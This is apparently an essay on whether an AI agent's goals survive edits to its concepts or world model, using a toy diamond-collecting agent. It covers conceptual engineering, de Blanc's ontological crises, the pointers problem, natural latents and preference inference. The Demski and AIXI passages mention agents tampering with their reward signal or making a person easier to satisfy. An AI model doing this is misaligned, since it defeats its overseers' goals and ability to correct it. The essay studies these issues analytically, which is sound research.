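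A limit on the size of each change doesn't limit where a series of changes ends up. Valtonen (2026), in *Conceptual Engineering*, makes this point against Belleri with a puzzle from Roderick Chisholm. In the Bible, Adam lives for 930 years and Noah for 950. Surely Adam could have lived for 931 years and still been Adam, and Noah for 949 and still been Noah. If so, each could have differed by another year, and then another. Chisholm trades all their other properties in the same gradual way, until everything that was true of Noah is true of Adam, and vice versa. David Lewis concluded that anyone who allows small changes in identity must allow big ones.

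The argument works because identity is *transitive*: if A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. Suppose that a concept's content makes it the concept it is, but that the concept can survive a small change in content. Let C1 be the original concept and C2 to C7 the results of six successive small revisions. Because each revision is small, C1 is the same concept as C2, C2 is the same concept as C3, and so on up to C7. By transitivity, C1 is the same concept as C7. But six small changes can add up to a large one, and if C7's content is very different from C1's, they are different concepts. This is a contradiction, so one of the assumptions is false.

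Valtonen uses marriage as an example. A first inquiry might ask about marriage between two people of the same sex, and a seventh about marriage among more than two people. Each revision could be small enough for the purposes of its own inquiry, but the first and last results may be about different things, so nobody could safely combine them.

The same can happen to the diamond agent. Suppose an engineer approves any edit that keeps the dot product between the new direction and the current one at 0.999 or above. Turning the direction by one degree gives 0.9998, so the engineer approves it. Fifty-three such turns move the direction from (0.8, 0.6) almost exactly to (0, 1), which is pure sparkle. Only the twenty-eighth turn changes how the agent classifies any of the four stones, when the cut glass starts to qualify. The final direction's dot product with the original is about 0.6, and the agent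 now takes anything that sparkles enough.

One way out is to say that a small change leaves the concepts close rather than identical. Closeness isn't transitive, so a series of small changes can still lead far from the original concept. Belleri can accept this, because the account is meant to show that an inquiry continues, which doesn't require the concept to stay the same. The lack of transitivity also suggests a better rule for the engineer, which is to compare every edit with the original direction rather than the latest one. Under that rule, the engineer would have to stop after two turns.

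The rule would also block improvements. The revision to (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.8 with the original, so the engineer would have to reject it even if it corrected a mistake. Valtonen makes a similar complaint about limits on whole series of inquiries. If conceptual engineers had fixed the outer limit of marriage at a union of a man and a woman, they could never have extended the concept beyond that.

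### What else could make it the same concept

The other way to resist Kocurek's argument is to deny that a concept's content determines which concept it is. If something else determines this, a concept can survive large changes in content, and the argument's first premise is false.

Valtonen favours *originalism*, Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye's theory that a concept's historical origin makes it the concept it is. In the twelfth century, "meat" covered anything edible, but it now covers only animal flesh. For an originalist, this is one concept whose content has narrowed, and the thought that onions are meat is the same thought that used to be true and is now false. The chain of small edits poses no problem on this view, because all fifty-three of the agent's new directions descend from the same starting point.

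An originalist still has to say when a new concept begins, and Valtonen's answer depends largely on people's intentions. Sainsbury and Tye tell the story of Madagascar in two ways. In one, Italian map-makers struggle with Marco Polo's ambiguous notes, conclude that Madagascar must be the island, and label it accordingly. They meant to follow Polo's usage, so they kept the old concept even though its referent moved. In the other, they give up on the notes and simply name the island "Madagascar", which creates a new concept but produces the same map. Similarly, an engineer who turns the agent's direction could mean to continue the old concept or start a new one, and the weights would be the same either way.

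Valtonen sees this freedom as an advantage for conceptual engineers, who can choose between a revision and a fresh start according to which the public would accept more easily. It doesn't help the agent's owner, because an originalist allows a concept's referent to shift while the concept stays the same. The owner could know that the agent still has its original concept without knowing whether it is still pursuing diamonds.

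A second candidate is function. In *The Revisionist's Rubric*, Prinzing (2018) argues that the objection about changing the subject fails whenever the old concept persists through the revision, and that the test for persistence is whether the concept's function stays the same. Sally Haslanger's example is the concept of a family. People now count many more groups as families than they once did, but they still use the concept to keep track of domestic life, including who raises children together and who shares property. Amie Thomasson likewise suggests that functions may be a better way to tell concepts apart than exact intensions and extensions.

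Belleri objects that one can describe a function coarsely or finely. If the function of "marriage" is to keep track of domestic life, it was the same in 1952 and 2019. If it is to keep track of domestic life under laws and customs centred on marriage between a man and a woman, it has changed. Evidence about how people use the word supports the first description, and evidence about their laws and institutions supports the second. Some concepts also seem to have several functions. Prinzing says that "marriage" tracks a legal status, upholds a religious sacrament and tracks a kind of exclusive romantic relationship. Prinzing concludes that when such functions can't be reconciled, engineers have to replace or eliminate the concept rather than revise it. As Valtonen notes, this brings back the discontinuity that the appeal to functions was meant to avoid.

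The diamond agent's concept has the same problem. The agent's training may not settle whether the concept's function is to find diamonds or only to find diamonds ready for a jeweller's window. The first function survives the revision to (1, 0), but the second does not if the engineer made the edit to include rough diamonds too.

The third candidate is a property in the world. Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, separates a word's meaning, which depends on social practice, from the concept it expresses, which depends on the thinker's relation to an objective property. The meaning can change while the concept stays tied to the same property. For instance, scientists once defined atoms as indivisible and now define them as divisible. Nothing satisfies both definitions, but they are competing accounts of the same subject. Sawyer's theory also explains how a whole community can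 be wrong about what something is. In Tyler Burge's example, a man knows how everyone defines "sofa" but suspects they are wrong about what sofas are.

This works for diamonds because chemistry supplies a property to tie the concept to. It is harder to say what would anchor a goal such as treating customers fairly. Sawyer holds that social concepts are related to moral truths. For example, a theory on which there can be no rape within marriage is incorrect because it gets the moral facts about consent wrong. A fairness goal could be anchored in this way only if there are moral facts about fairness.

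In *'You're changing the subject'*, Belleri objects that whether the subject stays the same can depend on people's descriptions as well as on the property. People in the 1950s may have referred to the same institution of marriage as people do now, but they thought of it as part of a very different social order, so a critic can reasonably say that the subject is different. Koch raises a simpler objection about words like "fish". If externalists are right, "fish" never included whales, and scientists found out what it had applied to all along. The word's extension then never changed, so Sawyer's separate notion of a concept isn't needed to explain how the subject stayed the same.

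Staying on the same subject may not be enough. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) describes a strengthened version of Strawson's objection, on which conceptual engineers fail to solve the original problem even when they don't change the subject. Similarly, an agent whose goal is still about diamonds can fail its owner by not delivering any.

### Topics and samesaying

Herman Cappelen rejects the second premise instead. He accepts that engineers replace one meaning with another, but argues that the topic can stay the same because topics are coarser than meanings. His evidence is how people report speech. Suppose one person says that Serena is strong, meaning strong for a tennis player, and another says it meaning strong for a celebrity. The two uses of "strong" have different extensions, yet a third person can correctly report that both said Serena is strong. Cappelen reasons that if they said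 the same thing, they were talking about the same topic, so a topic can stay the same when the extension changes.

Belleri replies with a case in which the difference matters more. A journalist is investigating whether guards tortured a prisoner. A United Nations definition counts any severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. A US Department of Justice definition requires pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant bodily function. The prisoner suffered organ failure, so reports written under both definitions state that the prisoner was tortured, and in one sense they agree. But if the prisoner's organs had not failed, the reports would have contradicted each other. The journalist could therefore insist that, strictly speaking, the reports never said the same thing. Belleri thinks a critic can almost always make this objection,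 which makes samesaying a poor test of whether the topic has changed.

Cappelen accepts that people can contest sameness of topic, but Sawyer's example of the atom raises a different problem. Two uses of "strong" count as the same topic only if their extensions overlap a good deal, and nothing fits both definitions of an atom. The fact that speakers can say the same thing with different uses of "strong" therefore doesn't explain how a topic could survive such a radical revision.

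In a later paper, Belleri argues that appeals to topics, functions and external referents share a weakness. Each gives a loose sense in which the subject stays the same, but a critic can always answer with a strict sense in which it doesn't. Neither side can win until they agree on which sense they mean. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, take the same variability as a reason to let "topic continuity" mean different things in different contexts. In one context, it may matter most that people go on understanding each other, and in another that they preserve whatever they cared about in the old concept. McPherson and Plunkett also treat continuity as one of a proposal's several merits, which a good proposal may sometimes sacrifice.

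### The tool and the role

Kocurek thinks the second premise seems plausible only because nobody has said what the topic is. A *conceptual tool* is something a thinker uses, such as a definition or a mental representation, to do a conceptual job, and the job is the *conceptual role*. An engineer can replace the tool that fills a role or move a tool to a different role. Whether either change also changes the topic depends on which question people are trying to answer.

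Kocurek's main example is Pluto. In 1992 astronomers began finding the belt of similar objects that Pluto belongs to, and in 2005 they announced another large one, Eris. If Pluto was a planet, they had no physical reason to exclude Eris or dozens of others. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that left Pluto out.

The role in this case is to be the meaning of the word "planet", and either the old or the new definition could fill it. The astronomers were asking which definition should fill that role, so a proposal to replace the old one answered their question and did not change the topic.

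If the astronomers had also wanted to keep the old definition under another label, such as "classical planet", they would have been holding the tool (the old definition) fixed and looking for a role for it. "Call it a classical planet" would have answered their question, and a new definition of "planet" would have been off topic. So keeping the role the same is neither necessary nor sufficient for staying on topic, and the same is true of keeping the tool. If the question is what to do about Pluto, the astronomers could change both and still be on topic.

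Kocurek makes this precise with David Lewis's model of topics. A topic divides possible worlds, the ways the world could be, into cells. Two worlds share a cell if they are the same in everything the topic covers. If the topic is the weather, for example, worlds with the same weather share a cell. A claim is on topic if it never splits a cell, meaning that it is true in all of a cell's worlds or in none of them. If the topic is how to define "planet", each cell contains the worlds in which the word has one particular definition. The claim that "planet" has the new definition is on topic because it is true throughout one cell and false in all the others. The claim that "classical planet" has the old definition is not on topic, because it splits cells: worlds with the same definition of "planet" can have different definitions of "classical planet".

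Kocurek notes that even an astronomer who proposed to define planets as things with green polka dots would be on topic, so that requirement is easy to meet. The solution also applies only to some questions. A child filling in a worksheet who asks what a planet is wants to know what the word covers now, and a new definition doesn't tell them. An astrophysicist who asks the same question in a talk, when all the facts are already in, is inviting colleagues to choose a definition. Kocurek suggests that philosophers usually ask their questions the way the astrophysicist does, but Strawson's complaint still holds when they ask the way the child does.

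### From concepts to goals

A goal also creates a role, because something in the agent has to pick out what the agent pursues. In the diamond agent, the direction v and the 0.9 threshold together are the tool that fills this role. Whether the goal survives an edit depends on whether the role or the tool was supposed to stay fixed.

An owner who wants diamonds needs the concept's role to stay the same. Any tool that picks out diamonds can fill that role, so replacing v with a better detector leaves the goal intact. But suppose a geologist uses the agent to survey a valley every year and compares the counts. The geologist needs the tool itself to stay the same, even though it misses rough diamonds. The revision to (1, 0) would make the agent better at finding diamonds, but this year's count would no longer be comparable with last year's. The geologist could still use the old tool in a new role,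 by having the agent photograph the stones that pass the threshold instead of collecting them, and the counts would remain comparable.

Whether something fills a role depends on how the role is described. A glass detector doesn't fill the role of picking out diamonds, but it can fill the role of deciding what goes into the vault, just as a definition about polka dots can fill the role of being the meaning of "planet". This is Belleri's problem about coarse and fine functions again. Astronomers can settle it by saying what they are asking, but the diamond agent can't, so the description has to come from the owner. The distinction can therefore establish whether the agent is still doing the owner's job, but not what the agent's own representation refers to.

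The criteria give these verdicts on the agent's three edits:

| Criterion | Erase v | Add 0.5v | Revise v to (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samesaying | No "yes" left to compare | Same loosely, different strictly | Same loosely, different strictly |
| Function | Nothing left to serve it | Changed, if the engineer wanted glass | Same, if described coarsely |
| External referent | Nothing left to refer | Still diamonds, with a different mistake | Still diamonds, with no mistakes on the four stones |
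| Limits within an inquiry | Broken | Broken, if glass is beyond the limit | Unbroken, if the owner left the meaning open |
| Origin | Concept lost | Same concept, new content | Same concept, new content |
| Tool and role | Role left empty | Role kept if it is only to choose stones for the vault | Role kept, tool replaced |

The row for the external referent is based on the assumption that the agent's representation was about diamonds to begin with. If so, the original agent made one mistake with the four stones: it left the rough diamond behind. With 0.5v added, it makes one mistake again, but this time it takes the glass instead. The number of errors is the same, although an owner might care a lot about which error the agent makes.

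Erasing a concept gets the most agreement, but the concept's role can remain after its detector is gone. The owner's instruction still exists, and the agent is still set up to collect stones that score highly. If an engineer later connects a new detector to supply the scores, the agent will pursue whatever that detector responds to. If it responds to diamonds, the owner could say that the old goal has resumed after an interruption, but if it responds to glass, the agent will fill the vault with glass.

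## Goals stated in a world model that is later replaced

An engineer who gives the diamond agent a new detector changes one concept and leaves the rest of its world model alone, but sometimes the whole model is replaced. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it uses to model the world. If the agent adopts a new ontology, a goal stated in the old terms may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*.

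De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent may predict the world better than before, but it can't tell which states in the new model have the right temperature. The Alignment Forum's entry *Ontological crisis* gives a similar human example, a believer who loses faith in God and finds that aims based on that faith no longer make sense.

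The agent's *utility function* U assigns a number to each state in the old ontology, O0. It assigns no number to states in the new ontology, O1, not even a low one, so the agent has no way to compare its plans.

An agent whose goal concerns only its own sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises the signal on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

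### Translating the goal

De Blanc's solution is a function φ (phi) that maps each state of the new ontology back to the old one. It runs in this direction because the utility function U is defined on old states, so an agent evaluating a new state has to look up the utility of the corresponding old state. The translated goal is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". Because φ is *stochastic*, it gives a probability distribution over old states for each new state, and the agent averages their utilities.

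The method works for *finite-state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states (states the agent can't observe directly). At each step, the agent takes an action x, and the model moves from its current state to the next with probabilities given by a matrix T(x). The agent then gets a sensor reading, and another matrix, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one. This is reasonable because both model the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

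To measure the match, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old ontology to the new one, which doesn't have to be a true inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To simulate an action in the new model, the agent translates the new model's state into the old model with φ, takes the action there, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

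De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q an approximation, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i))

This is zero when the two match, and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. The agent picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ [D(T1(x) ‖ φ⁻¹T0(x)φ) + D(T0(x) ‖ φT1(x)φ⁻¹)] + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹)

where each D adds up the divergences for every starting state. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, but then the sizes of the matrices don't match. De Blanc's prose describes the version given here.)

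Readers in an early forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, asked why the paper uses this divergence, whose value changes when P and Q are swapped. One thought it was premature to look for an algorithm when choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

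### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it steps into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end and neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

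De Blanc searched for φ by *hill climbing*, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima, and this was the best φ from ten runs:

| Old square | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

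Each column shows which old squares a new square corresponds to. The new middle square corresponds about equally to the old second and third squares. Multiplying U by the table picks out the bottom row, so the translated goal is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The same table gives a less clear-cut result for a goal that de Blanc doesn't consider. If the agent had wanted to be on the third square, U would be (0, 0, 1, 0), and the translated goal would be the table's row for that square, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). "Third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same square in the old corridor, but in the new one they describe the middle square and the fourth. The translated goal gives full value to the fourth and about half to the middle, although nobody decided that either square should count for more.

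The sensor explains most of the difference between the two goals. The right end has a reading of its own, so if φ matched the new right end to any other square, it would predict the wrong reading and be penalized. The inner squares all give the reading "neither", so only the predictions about movement can help determine which of them the new middle square corresponds to.

Suppose φ matched the middle square entirely to the old third square. To simulate a step to the right, the agent would translate its position to the old third square, step to the old right end, and translate that back to the new right end. The real step would take it to the fourth square, which had a probability of zero in the simulation, so the penalty would be infinite. If φ matched the middle square entirely to the old second square, the penalty would be infinite for a step to the left. The published values divide the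 middle square between the two, so the correct square has a probability of about 0.36 in both directions, and the penalty is about 1.5 bits for each. The weights in the translated goal therefore come from a compromise between prediction errors. They would have been the same whatever the agent wanted, because U does not appear in the formula that selects φ.

De Blanc says that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This fairly describes the old squares, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.851. But the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely than that to end up on each of its neighbours.

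The agent can stand still only at the ends of the corridor. In the old corridor, where its goal was to be on the third square, it could therefore be on that square at most every second step. In the new corridor, its best plan is to step back and forth between the middle and fourth squares, for an average utility of 0.748 per step. This plan happens to be as good as possible on either reading of the original goal. But if the agent could stand still anywhere and had the same translated goal, it would stay on the fourth square. If its owner had meant "third from the left", the agent's goal would have been retargeted.

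A goal is therefore more likely to carry over if the agent can check the concept in it directly against its observations. The agent could distinguish the old third square only by its position relative to other squares, and the discovery changed those positions. Better sensors might have helped, and so might a fuller statement of the goal. If the owner had said "two steps from the left end", it would have been clear which square the goal referred to.

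### Does an agent ever have to leave its ontology?

One objection to the idea of a crisis assumes that a programmer writes the agent's utility function and its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, in the same ontology. Learning then only shifts probability among possibilities that the ontology can already express. If the corridor agent's prior allows only four squares, it will explain the fifth by supposing that its steps sometimes fail. If the prior allows corridors of any length, the programmer must already have said what each is worth. In both cases the utility function still applies, although it may no longer reward what the programmer had in mind.

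De Blanc partly anticipates this in his proposal for real agents. The programmer would write the utility function for one ontology, and an algorithm would translate it into every other candidate ontology before the agent starts. The agent would then never have an ontological crisis while running, but the translation would still need a φ.

The objection is stronger against agents with handwritten ontologies than against trained ones. Training produces a neural network's concepts together with whatever goals it has, and further training can change both. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) treats changes in concepts as a normal part of learning. In Hu's model, concepts compete to explain new experience, and the one that gives the shorter description wins. Over time, concepts grow, shrink, split and merge.

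Splits and merges have different effects on goals. Suppose the revised diamond agent, which collects anything hard enough, learns to tell diamonds from the dealer's ceramic. A map back to its old ontology would send both new kinds to the old kind "hard stone", so the agent would still assign both full utility, even though it could tell them apart. On an externalist theory in which its goal was always about diamonds, the map would preserve a mistake that the agent could now correct.

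As an example of a merge, Hu mentions the morning star and the evening star, which Greek astronomers named separately and later recognised as one object, Venus. An agent might get a utility of 1 for reaching the evening star and −1 for reaching the morning star. If φ divides Venus evenly between them, reaching Venus has a utility of 0, the same as staying at home. The discovery leaves the agent indifferent to reaching Venus, even though the thing it wanted to reach exists and the agent now understands it better.

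### What a goal's variables point to

De Blanc's map connects two models, but either may be wrong about the world. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what a goal refers to outside any model. He argues that human values mostly concern *latent variables*, which a model infers rather than observes, such as a tree inferred from patterns of light. For example, people want others to be happy, not just look happy. They also care about the happiness of people they will never meet, so their values depend on facts they will never learn.

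A person's values concern the actual world rather than the person's estimate of it, but they are defined in terms of the person's model, which may contain things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopted this person's model to help them would make bad predictions. An AI that used a better model would find no ghosts in it, so the value would have no input. The pointers problem is to work out what it means for a model's latent variables to correspond to something real, whether they do, and what they correspond to.

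Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives low ranks to worlds whose news shows mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person wants killings kept out of the news. Watching what people do doesn't solve it either, because their behaviour depends only on their estimates of the world. An observer also can't learn from their behaviour whether they care about people they can't affect.

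A goal can still be harmful even if the thing it refers to doesn't exist. Suppose an agent that wants ghosts to be happy becomes 99 per cent sure that there are none. If there are no ghosts, all its actions have the same utility, so its choices depend entirely on the remaining 1 per cent. It will behave exactly as if it were certain that ghosts existed. It would do the same at one chance in a million, and would stop pursuing the goal only if the probability fell to zero.

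Wentworth borrowed the name of the problem from Abram Demski, whose 2017 post *Stable Pointers to Value* was about a different threat to a goal, interference by the agent itself. Demski imagines a box that calculates utility. One kind of agent predicts the box's output and plans to make it high, which it can do by tampering with the box. Another kind, which Demski takes from Daniel Dewey's work, uses the current box to evaluate each possible future. The current box assigns no extra utility to futures in which it has been tampered with, so this agent leaves the box alone.

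Demski calls this the easy problem. It gets hard when nobody can build the box, for example when the goal is to satisfy a human being. The agent then has to learn what the person wants, and it might do better by making the person easier to satisfy. In a 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's post, Demski separates several such problems that people had been discussing under one name.

Dewey's design doesn't protect a goal against a change of ontology. The utility function evaluates futures as the agent's model describes them, so replacing the model changes the function's inputs. The agent could therefore preserve its utility function exactly and still end up pursuing something other than its original goal.

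### Concepts that other models must contain

Some latent variables are easier to translate than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that one of its concepts will translate into another agent's model without knowing which concepts that model uses. They call the agents Alice and Bob and consider two observations, X1 and X2, such as two parts of the same object. Their theorem has three conditions:

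- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X1 and X2.
- **Mediation.** Once an agent knows the value of its latent variable Λ, learning X1 tells it nothing more about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ). This has to hold for Alice's latent and for Bob's.
- **Redundancy.** Alice can work out her latent from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

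A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that when the first two conditions hold, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose a jeweller splits a stone in two, and each piece shows what the stone is made of and has its own random scratches. Alice's latent is the material. She can identify it from either piece, and once she knows it, she can't learn anything about one piece from the scratches on the other. Bob's latent is the mine the stone came from, and each mine produces only one material. His latent also explains everything the two pieces have in common, so anyone who knows the mine can work out the material. But a goal about whether the first piece has a scratch might not translate into Bob's terms, because the mine doesn't determine whether that piece is scratched.

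The proof generalises this. Bob's latent has to contain anything that X1 and X2 share, since otherwise it wouldn't explain the connection between them. Alice can read her latent from either observation, so X1 and X2 share it, and Bob's latent must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary. Suppose Bob uses X1 as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X1 can't learn anything more about it from X2. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent would have to be a function of X1. Bob could equally have used X2, so her latent would have to be a function of X2 as well.

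A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out why the theorem has to require mediation of Alice's latent too. Without that requirement, her latent could be a constant, which anyone can translate because it contains no information. But the part of the proof that guarantees translation uses only the redundancy of her latent and the mediation of Bob's. This helps with goals, because a concept used in a goal can translate without being a natural latent. For example, two real pieces of a stone also share a colour and a history, so "diamond" doesn't explain everything they have in common and isn't a natural latent. It still translates if Alice can recognise diamond from either piece.

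Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable portion is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated portions are roughly independent. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent might therefore be able to keep its goal when it switches from classical to quantum physics. If the quantum model makes the same predictions as the classical one about two portions of gas and accounts for any correlation between them, the quantum model's variables determine the temperature, even if they don't include atoms.

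The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the remaining uncertainty about the first answer averages about 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the answer to within twice that, or about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from very nearly fair coins, where it can reach one bit. A goal that depends on these coins could therefore translate badly even though the average error is small.

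An agent in an ontological crisis may find it hard to meet the condition that its old and new models agree on observables. If the corridor agent starts at the left end and takes three steps right, its old model predicts the reading "right end" and its new one predicts "neither". The agent may have discovered its mistake through a disagreement like this. The theorem covers only the parts of the world on which the two models still agree.

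Natural latents also don't always exist. The discussion of an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, treats it as an open question which environments and agents produce many of them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the literature for having too few worked examples and connecting the mathematics to them too loosely. "Diamond" seems a much better candidate for a natural latent than "easy to understand", because ease depends on who is trying to understand. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the extreme case of AI systems so alien that nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into their ontologies.

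Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, someone has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents still need to work out which words refer to which latents.

### When an editor replaces the model

An agent that learns a new world model has observations that support both the old model and the new one, and it can keep the old one long enough to compare them. The comparison may even be easy. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA training recovers a world's latent variables up to a linear transformation, if those variables have a Gaussian distribution and change over time in a suitable way. If two networks both recovered the same variables in this way, their representations would be linear transformations of each other.

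When an outside editor changes the model, there is less reason to expect the new model to resemble the old one, because the edit need not respond to any evidence and the edited model may predict worse. The editor may also overwrite the old model without supplying φ. The part of the network that evaluates states then reads whatever is now where the old concept was, without any translation.

The corridor shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent stores its goal as a square's number, and an editor installs the five-square model with the squares numbered from left to right:

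| Original goal | Translated with φ | Read by number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right end (square 4) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Third square | (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

The goal that φ carried over cleanly, the right end, is now off by one square, and the goal that φ spread out keeps only one meaning, "third from the left". If the editor had given the number 5 to the extra square in the middle, the right end would have kept its number and the first goal would still refer to it. De Blanc wanted labels to make no difference, but without a map they determine what each goal refers to. The agent whose goal was the right end used to stand still there. It now keeps stepping on and off the fourth square, and an observer could easily conclude that it had lost the ability to stay at the end.

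An editor who wants to preserve goals can supply a translation along with the edit. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives conditions under which this works for goals that are weighted sums of features, as the diamond agent's score is. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear function that computes the old features from the new ones in every possible case. If it also reproduces a human evaluator's beliefs about the old features, the new features can represent both the evaluator's feedback and every goal stated in the old features. Such a translation is also necessary if the goals may put any weights on the old features.

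Suppose an editor replaces the diamond agent's two numbers, hardness h and sparkle s, with their sum a = h + s and their difference b = h − s. The old score 0.8h + 0.6s translates linearly into 0.7a + 0.1b. If the editor changes the weights to match, the agent's decisions stay the same. If the editor forgets, the later stage computes 0.8a + 0.6b, which equals 1.4h + 0.2s. The cut diamond then scores 1.6, the rough diamond 1.4, the glass 0.2 and the chalk 0. The agent now collects only the two diamonds, so the mistake looks like an improvement on these four stones.

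After an erasure, there may be no adequate translation. Removing the agent's direction v leaves only a stone's position along (−0.6, 0.8). The cut diamond at (1, 1) and a soft, dull stone at (0.2, 0.4) both have position 0.2, although the dull stone used to score only 0.4. The edited agent represents the two stones identically, so no φ can make its goal favor one over the other.

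## Telling a changed goal from a changed belief or a lost skill

Suppose the diamond agent starts storing cut glass after an edit. It may still want diamonds but mistake glass for them, or it may now want anything that sparkles. The edit may also have left it unable to tell stones apart, and it stores glass because most of the stones around it are glass. The owner can't easily tell which has happened by looking in the vault.

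The original agent had only one score and one threshold, so its beliefs couldn't be separated from its goals. A more complex agent could estimate how likely a stone is to be diamond or glass, assign a value to each, and collect the stone if its expected value is above 0.5. After one edit, this agent is 90 per cent sure that a piece of glass is a diamond, and it values diamonds at 1 and glass at 0. After a different edit, it is 90 per cent sure that the piece is glass, and it values glass at 1 and diamonds at 0. Both versions give the piece an expected value of 0.9 and collect it. They will also search the same places, because the mistaken agent believes the glassworks is full of diamonds.

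The two agents act differently once they get evidence about what the stone is. Suppose a dealer's certificate, of a kind that is right 95 per cent of the time, reads "glass". The mistaken agent had given odds of 9 to 1 that the stone was a diamond. It now divides those odds by 19 (0.95/0.05), which lowers the probability to 0.32, and puts the stone down. The other agent becomes more than 99 per cent sure that it has found what it wants.

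One certificate may not be enough, though. If the mistaken agent had started out 99 per cent sure, it would still be 84 per cent sure after reading the certificate, and it would keep the glass. It would need a second, independent certificate to change its mind.

### What behaviour leaves open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem remains even for an observer who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation, with or without certificates. The paper describes an agent by its *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation, and its *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases, false beliefs and limits. The agent's complete behaviour, its *policy* π, is then p(R).

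Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof picks the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So an agent that keeps its glass after ten certificates may want glass, or it may want diamonds and have a planner that ignores certificates. It might even hate glass and always do the opposite of what it wants.

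Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out the silly ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to generate the agent's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Several silly explanations are barely longer than that description. In one, the agent wants nothing and its planner simply outputs the behaviour. In another, the agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does.

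A sensible explanation has to contain more information, such as how often the agent confuses glass with diamonds and in what light. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be longer, although they argue for this informally rather than prove it. They do show that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the explanation's length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one with the opposite goal. These results depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right answer is one character long, but they hold for languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

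People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these from observing behaviour alone. The certificate test depends on a similar assumption, that the edited agent still changes its beliefs in response to evidence.

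### Assumptions that restore an answer

Economists have a similar problem when they infer what people want from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the assumptions that make the inference possible. A common one is that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions. An observer who assumed this about the diamond agent would conclude that it wants glass, but editing a concept could make those beliefs incorrect.

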